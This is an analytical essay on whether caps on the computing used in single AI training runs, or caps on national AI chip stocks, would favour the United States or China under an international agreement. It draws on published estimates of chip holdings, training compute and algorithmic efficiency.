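# Limits on single AI training runs versus caps on national chip holdings: which favours the United States and which favours China

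## What would be limited, and where the two countries start

An international agreement to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could limit how much computing goes into building any single AI model. It could also limit how many AI chips each country holds. The United States and China lead the field, and any such agreement would need both of them. But the United States has roughly nine times China's AI computing power, so the same rule can restrict one country much more than the other. Which country it restricts more depends on what the rule limits.

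### Training runs and AI chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Chips pass huge amounts of text and other data through the model in batches, adjusting the parameters a little after each one to bring the model's outputs closer to the desired ones. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), a type of arithmetic operation, that it takes.

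What counts as one run depends partly on the definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes any process that optimises a model's parameters. This covers pre-training, the long first stage on general data, and later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, uses "training compute" more narrowly, for a model's final run, excluding the experiments that led up to it.

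Those experiments, the many smaller runs in which a lab tries out ideas before committing to a big one, use a lot of computing. The same chips also handle inference, the computing behind every chatbot answer and every step an AI agent takes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to computing equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. It split its computing that year about evenly between research and inference, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. One analyst, in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, called it "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to use around half its chips for three months on one run.

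Chips are also the part of AI development that governments can count, because they are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are files that people can copy at almost no cost. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that large-scale AI work often needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, that owners can keep others from using their chips, and that computing power is easy to measure and report. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that monitoring production looks feasible because few firms can make the chips: the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the most advanced lithography machines.

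### From chips to FLOP

Four numbers determine the size of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. AI chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, with a chip twice as fast as an H100 counting as two. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent delivers about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 3.5×10^19 a day, and all the calculations below use that rate. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents take about 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP and more than nine months to complete one of 10^27 FLOP.

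MIRI's figures are based on a higher speed per chip. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, or about 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, two and a half times the rate above. They assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which roughly double an H100's peak speed, and call these parameters "realistic but optimistic". The choice of rate doesn't affect a comparison of the two countries if both get the same rate from their chips, but every training time is 60% shorter at MIRI's rate.

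### A limit on use and a limit on holdings

A per-run ceiling limits the total FLOP used in any single training run, and it is the same for every country. A lab that respects the ceiling may own any number of chips and carry out many permitted runs at once. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets such a ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, which is less than was used to train many models already in use.

A national stock cap limits the total AI chips a country may hold, measured in H100-equivalents, regardless of how it uses them. A cap set at each country's current holdings is a freeze. No export rule works quite like this, but American policy debates already focus on the same quantity. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) describes a proposal by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, to allow chip sales to China only while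 total American data-centre computing is at least 10 times China's.

A per-run ceiling limits the total FLOP used in a training run. A stock cap limits the number of chips and their speed but not how long they run, so a country under a cap can still complete a very large run if it is willing to wait or to take chips away from other work.

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits the size of training runs or the number of AI chips a country may hold. Researchers have drafted several proposals, but the US–China talks of 2026 have not produced either limit.

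### How many chips each country has

The most recent estimate of the compute ratio, American holdings divided by Chinese holdings, is about 9 to 1. It comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. In April 2026, AI Frontiers put the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. These figures are uncertain because the ratio changes depending on whether chips are sorted by owner, location or user.

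Ownership is the best documented of the three. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates it from company disclosures and analysts' reports, and assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, which counts chips in H100-equivalents, and give a world total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to named companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and even the low end of that range is large compared with the 1.12 million attributed to China.

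On the American side, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents, or 13 for every one in the Chinese category. But the Chinese category leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median lowers the ratio to about 8 to 1, while the low end of the range gives 10 to 1 and the high end 5 to 1. All three ratios would be somewhat higher if other American owners were included. The uncertainty about smuggling alone spans most of the range of published ratios.

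Counting computing power by location rather than by owner gives the United States a smaller lead. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Much of the difference between the two counts probably comes from American companies' data centres in third countries, which count as American only by owner.

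The third method asks what Chinese companies can use, and it is the least favourable to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every channel it could identify:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
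| Remote access to data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The ratio on this count would be about 6 to 1 if the United States had the use of everything else in the world, which it doesn't. The largest entry is also the least certain, because it rests on a simulation whose biggest variable is a single cluster in Johor, Malaysia. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses that cluster through the American company Oracle. The negotiators of a stock cap would have to decide which country those chips count towards. They could be American under a rule based on ownership, Malaysian under one based on location, and Chinese under one based on use.

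The H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit because it measures arithmetic speed but not memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale to China under American export controls, has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, from the same period, yet ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. The unit may overstate the performance of Chinese-made chips, since Epoch AI warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not match their real performance. Estimates of Huawei's output also differ. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

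After allowing for smuggling, 9 to 1 seems a fair central figure for the chips that each country's companies own, but it is probably too high for the chips that Chinese companies can access. Most of the underlying counts stop at the end of 2025, and both countries' stocks have grown since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that new computing capacity doubles every nine months.

### The largest training runs

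Less is publicly known about training runs than about chips. The largest known run produced xAI's Grok 4, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP. The American maximum is probably higher by now, because Grok 4 dates from 2025 and the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The leading labs also seldom publish the size of their runs.

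The best available figure for China is older and smaller, at about 2.5×10^25 FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's test scores, so individual entries can be far off. Newer Chinese models may have taken much more compute. Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot, a Beijing lab, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, but training compute also depends on how much data the model was trained on and how many of its parameters are active at a time. The published figures put the two countries' largest runs a factor of 20 apart, but they do not measure the gap in late 2026.

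### A standing example

To compare the two limits using round numbers, suppose for illustration that the United States holds 9 million H100-equivalents and China 1 million, and that their largest training runs so far are 10^27 and 10^26 FLOP. These figures keep Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 but understate both stocks. Five American companies alone owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and China's total, including smuggled chips, was closer to 2 million. The assumed American run is twice the size of Grok 4's and the Chinese run four times the size of Doubao-pro's, to allow for larger undisclosed runs. If both countries hold twice as many chips as assumed, the ratio stays the same and a given training run on a fixed share of the chips would take half as long.

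In the example, a 10^27 run over 90 days occupies about 320,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of American holdings. A 10^26 run over the same period occupies about 32,000, or 3.2% of China's. Both countries could train far larger models with the chips they already have if they pooled them and gave up enough of the experiments and user services that now run on the other chips.

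## How a ceiling on single training runs works and whom it stops first

A per-run ceiling would stop either country from pooling its chips for one enormous run. Developers and inspectors would first have to agree on how to count the computing power used in a run, because whether a model is legal can depend on the method.

### What counts as one run

Estimates of training compute usually start from a rule of thumb. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and during training each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. Two of them go into producing the model's output and four into working out how to correct it. This gives

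training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only the active ones count in the formula. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an older Moonshot model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training. The formula then gives about 3×10^24 FLOP.

That figure leaves out everything Moonshot did to the model after pre-training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that regulators leave out later training too, although they accept that it can make a model much more capable. They argue that the known scaling laws (regular relationships between compute and performance) concern pre-training, and that leaving out later training would save regulators from measuring a model again whenever its developer adjusted it. Scholefield, Martin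 and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that researchers disagree about whether to count later training, or even the computing a model uses in operation.

DeepSeek made R1 by giving its V3 model further training in reasoning. Scher and colleagues put V3 at 3×10^24 FLOP and R1 at about 4×10^24, but the two are the same size if only pre-training counts. Both figures are rounded, so the further training may have taken well under 10^24 FLOP. It probably still took more than 10^23, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for modifying an existing model.

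Besides counting later training, their draft treaty requires developers to count either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher. Switching to 8-bit numbers can therefore speed up a run but doesn't reduce the amount of computing a developer must report. The definitions limit a post-training run to 10^23 FLOP but don't specify whether several such runs on the same model are added together. If each counts separately, ten runs could put as much computing into an existing model as a new one may use in total.

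Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would count the most computation. His total includes every computation that could have influenced the finished model, going back to the point where a person made a significant change to the material. A fine-tuned model's total therefore includes the original model's FLOP, and a distilled model's total includes the FLOP of the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. But trial models that people examine and discard don't count, so the total would exclude most of a lab's experiments.

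Suppose a developer spends 5×10^23 FLOP training a small model on text generated by a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would count 5×10^23, which is under their ceiling, while Aguirre would count slightly more than 10^26.

The location of the chips doesn't affect any of these totals. If three data centres each contribute 4×10^23 FLOP to the same model, the run is 1.2×10^24 FLOP. Training across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite research from Google DeepMind that cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold. They also describe a way to track the total using a secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor would record how much computation had gone into each intermediate result and pass the figure on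 as a receipt, and the receipts would add up to the total for the finished model. A separate cap on each chip wouldn't limit the total, since a developer could split one large run into many small ones. The secure processors don't exist yet, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect them to need several years of research.

### What the proposals would ban, license and leave free

Scher and colleagues divide training runs into three bands. Nobody may carry out a run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit the code, the data and a FLOP estimate in advance, and may use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts, so each government could block the other's runs in this band. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The treaty's technical body could also authorise larger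 runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

Other proposals put the line much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found compute thresholds in four of them:

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence, registration or monitoring above (FLOP) | Limits on speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
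| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, but see below | – | 10^20 for a cluster, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^19, licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ban above 10^20 for running a model, extra checks on clusters above 10^18 |

The 10^25 figure is less firm than the others. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a strict limit, but the paper it comes from, by Al Ramiah and colleagues including Koopmanschap, gives it as an example of an initial ceiling. Crossing that ceiling would trigger closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

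*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) is a plan to prevent human extinction by AI for at least 20 years. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for it. The plan's speed limit may matter more than its ceiling. At the limit of 10^19 FLOP per second, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes more than three years, and a developer could complete at most about 8×10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If the speed limit applies to the training cluster, the plan would in practice hold most runs below 10^26 FLOP, even though it looks as permissive as Aguirre's.

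Aguirre's own speed limit is ten times higher, equal to the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. It applies to running a finished model, so it would restrict how much work a single model could do at once but would not slow training.

Earlier proposals cover an even wider range. Scholefield and colleagues list thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, though most of these trigger regulation rather than a ban. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would ban all runs above 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

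The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. MIRI set its ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, well below what the leading models of 2025 used, partly because better algorithms would make a model trained with that much computing more capable by the time an agreement took effect. A run that size cost about a million dollars. MIRI acknowledges the drawback that a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than one of 10^26 on 100,000.

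Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Whichever country did better under the original ceiling could therefore block a lasting change.

### How much each ceiling costs each country

A country's burden is the number of factors of ten by which the ceiling cuts its largest training run:

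burden = log10(largest run so far ÷ ceiling), or zero if the ceiling is above that run

In the standing example, the largest American run is 10^27 FLOP and the largest Chinese run 10^26.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | American burden | Chinese burden | Largest permitted American run compared with the Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 10 times as large |
| 10^26 | 1 | 0 | Equal |
| 10^25 | 2 | 1 | Equal |
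| 10^24 | 3 | 2 | Equal |

The last column assumes that neither country trains anything larger than its record so far unless the ceiling forces it lower.

A ceiling of 10^27 restricts neither country at first. Lowering it to 10^26 forces only the United States to cut back and erases its whole lead in the size of runs. Any further reduction shrinks both countries' largest runs by the same factor, so the difference between their total reductions stays at a factor of ten, the size of the original gap.

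China would therefore prefer a ceiling at its own frontier, 10^26 in the example, which would remove the American lead without shrinking China's largest training runs. A ceiling of 10^24 would make those runs 100 times smaller without further improving China's position relative to the United States. China would want the lower ceiling only for another reason, such as fear of what larger models could do.

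When the ceiling limits both countries, their largest permitted runs are the same size, even though the United States has nine times as many chips as China. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP occupies about 320 H100-equivalents, which either country could easily spare. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy almost a third of China's chips, so chip supply would limit China's runs before the ceiling did. Chip holdings therefore affect the size of a country's runs only when the ceiling is high, though under a low ceiling the United States would still have far more chips left for other uses.

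The burden measure is imperfect because a tenfold cut in compute doesn't reduce a model's abilities by any fixed amount, and because the measure is based on the largest run so far rather than the one a lab is planning. For example, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is twice the size of Grok 4's run, the largest that Epoch AI knows of, but at fivefold growth a year the leading runs double in about five months. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, and an American lab may already have done so.

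### Testing the claim that a ceiling favours China

Real models are less clear-cut than the example. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) reports that it has 49 billion active parameters, and Kili Technology, a company that sells training data services, puts its training data at 32 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives about 9×10^24 FLOP for pre-training. The table compares this with other published estimates and shows the burden each ceiling would impose if that model were its country's largest.

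| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Burden at 10^26 | Burden at 10^25 | Burden at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | United States | 5×10^26 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Doubao-pro | China | 2.5×10^25 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 9×10^24 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | United States | 5×10^24 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4×10^24 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 3×10^24 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
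| Kimi K2 | China | 3×10^24 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104.2 billion active parameters, more than twice as many as V4-Pro, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Its training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the number used to train K2, and would reach 2×10^25 with the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used. Reaching 10^26 would take 160 trillion tokens.

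The claim holds up well at 10^26. Every Chinese run in the table is below that ceiling, and K3 very probably is too, while Grok 4's run is five times the ceiling. Chinese labs could carry on as they are while the leading American ones cut back. K3's performance also suggests that China could stay competitive in some uses with runs that the ceiling would allow. The Information reported that K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. However, this is only one leaderboard, and American labs have released stronger models since.

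China could also carry out the training runs that such a ceiling allows. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI had earlier put an Amazon site, then the largest known, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 is at least that big, Horinger has at least 49,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

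The claim is much weaker for a ceiling of 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used three times as much computing as Scher and colleagues would allow, and V4-Pro used nine times as much. Chinese labs would have to return to smaller runs than those that first made them internationally competitive. The United States would lose more, at 2.7 orders of magnitude against China's 1.4, but China would also give up its leading models.

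A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, which falls in between, would catch Doubao-pro and probably K3. V4-Pro would fit under it by only about 6×10^23 FLOP, so the counting rules could decide whether it complies. According to Kili Technology, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for different fields and then distilled their abilities into V4. If inspectors counted that training too, V4-Pro could easily exceed the limit.

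Distillation also complicates the case for China. Some observers believe that Chinese developers have kept up largely by training on the outputs of American models, though Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenges that view. If the view is even partly right, a ceiling that stopped American labs from building larger models would eventually leave Chinese labs with less to learn from. Aguirre's counting rule would also add an American model's FLOP to the total for any Chinese model distilled from it.

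On the published figures, a ceiling between about 2.5×10^25 and 5×10^26 FLOP would constrain only the United States. None of the four bans in the table of proposals falls in that range, although the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* might constrain only the United States too. The range would be narrower if a Chinese lab had already completed a larger run without publishing its size, as the standing example assumes.

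### Models trained before the agreement

Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models from before the agreement, even those above the ceiling. They counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers have published the parameters of many of these, so anyone may already have a copy, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop their use. But they think an agreement could prevent large modifications, so they limit further training to 10^23 FLOP.

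This concession mainly benefits the country that is ahead, because both countries face the same ceiling on new runs but keep the models they already have. With a ceiling of 10^24 in the standing example, the United States would keep a model trained with 1,000 times the permitted compute, and China one trained with 100 times. The compute needed for a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. At that pace, a new 10^24 model would match China's old one after about four years and America's after about six. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict the research behind this progress. If that worked, the old models would stay ahead for longer, which would prolong the US lead.

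A kept model is useful for more than answering its users' questions. Fortune (2026) reported that three American companies were already building on Moonshot's models. The coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash gives some of its simpler work to Kimi K2.6. The AI lab Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its own model, Inkling. Under a ceiling, the owner of a powerful old model could likewise use it to produce training data for smaller, permitted models. Scher and colleagues wouldn't count the old model's FLOP toward the new model's total, though their inspectors would see the data and could refuse approval. Aguirre would count it, so no model trained above the ceiling could be used to produce training data for a permitted one.

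Owners could improve the old models only a little. By the same rule of thumb, 10^23 FLOP would train Kimi K2 on about 520 billion more tokens, or 3% of what it had in pre-training. K3, which has more active parameters, would get only 160 billion. Either amount is probably enough to teach a model recent facts or a new task, but not to rebuild it. The country with the bigger models could train them on fewer extra tokens under the same limit.

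The effect of a ceiling also depends on who else can use the models that companies keep. DeepSeek published V4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it, and Moonshot made K3 open as well. The most capable American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through a service that the owner can shut off. American companies would therefore keep using China's best open models as well as their own, while Chinese companies could lose access to America's.

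A requirement to delete every model above the ceiling would favour China. Governments could enforce it for closed models but not for files already copied around the world, so the United States would lose its best models while China would in practice keep most of its own.

Exempting old models also gives both countries a reason to finish one very large run before the agreement takes effect. MIRI expects the agreement to take effect in a year or two, which leaves enough time for such a run. If each country in the standing example put 30% of its chips into a final 90-day run, the United States could keep a model trained with about 8.5×10^27 FLOP and China one trained with about 9.5×10^26. The US model would have used about nine times as much compute, the same ratio as the two countries' chip holdings. Negotiators could prevent this by exempting only models that existed when the talks began,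 but the United States would give up the larger run.

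## What the country with more chips can still do under a per-run ceiling

A per-run ceiling on both countries limits their largest new training runs to the same size, but it doesn't limit how many of these runs each country can complete. If each country in the standing example uses half its chips for training and the ceiling is 10^26 FLOP, the United States can complete about 570 full-size runs a year with 4.5 million H100-equivalents devoted to training, and China can complete about 63 with 500,000.

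Without the ceiling, the United States could use its chips to train a single model with 5.7×10^28 FLOP in a year. With the ceiling, the 500 or so extra runs are useful only for what researchers learn from them and what the separate models can do, so the United States may do better to use many of the chips for something else. The chips would also be useful if it ever decided to break the agreement.

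### Uses for the surplus chips

The most direct use of the extra chips is to run more experiments at full scale. Labs usually try out an idea on small models and have to guess whether it will work on a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient in one of 10^25. A lab that tried it only on small runs could easily dismiss it. With 570 full-size runs a year, American labs could test about eleven ideas a week at the largest scale the ceiling allows, while Chinese labs could test about one.

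Small experiments need so few chips that neither country would run short. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared training methods using runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, which one H100-equivalent completes in about seven hours. China's 500,000 chips could complete more than 600 million of those a year, far more than researchers have ideas to test. The American surplus therefore matters mainly for experiments close to the ceiling in size, and under a lower ceiling those need less compute too. At 10^24 FLOP, China could complete 6,300 full-size runs a year and the United States 57,000, but researchers would probably learn little from the last 50,000. China therefore has a reason to want a ceiling below its own frontier even if it doesn't fear larger models.

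The surplus chips can also run AI systems that do research, writing code, designing experiments and analysing the results. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI lab Anthropic, argues that this makes a lead in chips compound, because more chips allow more experiments, the experiments lead to better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wrote the paper to argue for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

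The remaining use is deployment, which means running finished models in the economy and the military. If a ceiling made the two countries' models equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. Parrack also gives a figure of 17 times, which the standing example reproduces if China puts half its chips into research and the United States matches it with 500,000 of its own. China then has 500,000 chips left for deployment and the United States has 8.5 million. This assumes that only one American lab matches China. If three competing labs each did, the United States would have 7.5 million left, or 15 times as many as China.

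China's cheaper models could offset part of the American advantage in computing. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Ameya Kanitkar of the AI measurement company Larridin, who finds that Chinese models handle around 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. If they also used a fifth of the computing, the American advantage on those tasks would shrink from 9 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. But American companies can run the same open Chinese models on their own chips, which would restore the original ratio.

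The United States therefore keeps an advantage in deployment under any per-run ceiling, and that advantage grows as AI systems do more of the world's work. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Chris Miller suggests that chips for running models have more to do with productivity than with particular national security uses. A government with fewer chips may still accept this disadvantage if it mainly fears its rival's most advanced model, but would find that much harder if it fears falling behind economically.

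### Better models from the same FLOP

The ceiling stays fixed while the models under it improve, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing. Analysts describe the combined result as effective compute:

effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency compared with a starting year

At the historical rate that MIRI cites, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then match a run of 3×10^26 at the starting efficiency after one year, and 9×10^26 after two. An American lab that cut its runs from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP would therefore return to its old level in a little over two years.

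Without a ceiling, the country with more chips would have advanced much further. Training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, which together multiply effective compute by 15. Growth in training compute accounts for about 60% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, and a per-run ceiling stops this larger source of growth. Anthropic likewise attributes most of the historical improvement in AI to the use of more computing.

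A newer estimate of the part that remains is lower. Patel and Han trained models using different combinations of typical published designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9-fold a year.

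That figure covers only pre-training, public methods and very small models. It could be too low for the leading labs, which also have unpublished methods and do larger runs that benefit from designs that barely help small ones. It could also be too high, since Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models. A ceiling would rule out some future gains, because a lab limited to 10^26 FLOP couldn't benefit from a design that helps only at 10^28.

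Data from OpenAI suggest that progress has recently been much faster. In November 2026 it published the log-perplexity of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code:

log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A model that predicts text better has a lower log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

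This doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because a bigger run also lowers log-perplexity. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at about the same time, while also making its runs larger. If this explanation is right, a ceiling would have prevented part of the improvement, and another part came from a backlog of research that OpenAI can use only once. The threefold rate still seems a reasonable assumption for the calculations below, but the true rate could be well above or below it.

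Progress also depends on the supply of chips for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats computing power as the bottleneck on algorithmic progress, partly to keep its model simple. If computing power is the bottleneck, a limit on total chips would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as limit the size of runs. A per-run ceiling would limit only the size of runs, because labs could keep adding chips for experiments.

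### How much faster research would go

Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times faster when the two labs' models are equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the computing advantage because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and additional researchers often duplicate each other's work.

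A simple formula with one exponent for diminishing returns connects the two numbers:

relative research speed = (compute ratio)^a

Solving 3.5^a = 1.9 gives an exponent of about 0.51, so Parrack's estimate is close to a square-root rule. Under that rule, a lab needs four times as many chips to double its research speed. The exponent would be 1 if there were no diminishing returns and 0 if extra chips didn't help.

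The exponent probably depends on whether people or AI systems do the research. Suppose research speed is proportional to the square root of the number of experiments multiplied by the square root of effective labour. If people do all the work, more chips increase only the number of experiments, and the exponent is 0.5. If AI systems do it, more chips also provide more researchers. If effective labour grows only as the square root of the number of AI researchers, because they work in parallel, the exponent rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

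The table shows the effect of different exponents for Parrack's 3.5-fold lab advantage and for the ninefold national one. It also shows how long the United States would take to become ten times as efficient as China, enough to make up for the tenfold lead in run size it loses under a ceiling of 10^26. The calculation assumes that American efficiency triples each year, that Chinese efficiency grows more slowly, in line with China's research speed, and that no advances spread between the countries.

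| Exponent | Speed with 3.5 times the compute | Years to a tenfold lead | Speed with 9 times the compute | Years to a tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 2.4 |

With Parrack's numbers, the ceiling would at first erase the American lead in effective compute for new models, but better algorithms would restore it after about four and a half years. At the 1.9-fold annual gain implied by Patel and Han's results, restoring the lead would take nearly eight years. The exponent changes the timing a lot, but the United States is eventually ahead in every row.

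Extra research effort might also stop helping beyond some point. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* models a limit on how much research effort can usefully run in parallel, which better technology can raise over time. If American labs were already close to this limit, their surplus chips would add little to research and be worth more in deployment.

The 3.5-fold figure applies only while companies in both countries work separately. Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese-owned and smuggled chips add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly what OpenAI alone had access to at the end of 2025. If Beijing pooled these chips in one programme while American labs kept competing, the largest American lab would have no computing advantage over that programme. The United States would still have several such labs, but they would repeat much of each other's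 work and keep their best results secret from one another.

### Whether the gains stay at home

The table doesn't account for what the two countries learn from each other. Chinese and American labs read each other's papers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances by one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen.

A ceiling makes this spread of discoveries more valuable to China than it is now. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that if two labs benefit equally from the same discovery, a tenfold gap in computing remains tenfold. But a binding ceiling closes the gap in run size, so two countries that also share every discovery would have roughly equal new models. Extra chips can restore an American lead in new models only if American labs keep some of their discoveries to themselves for a while.

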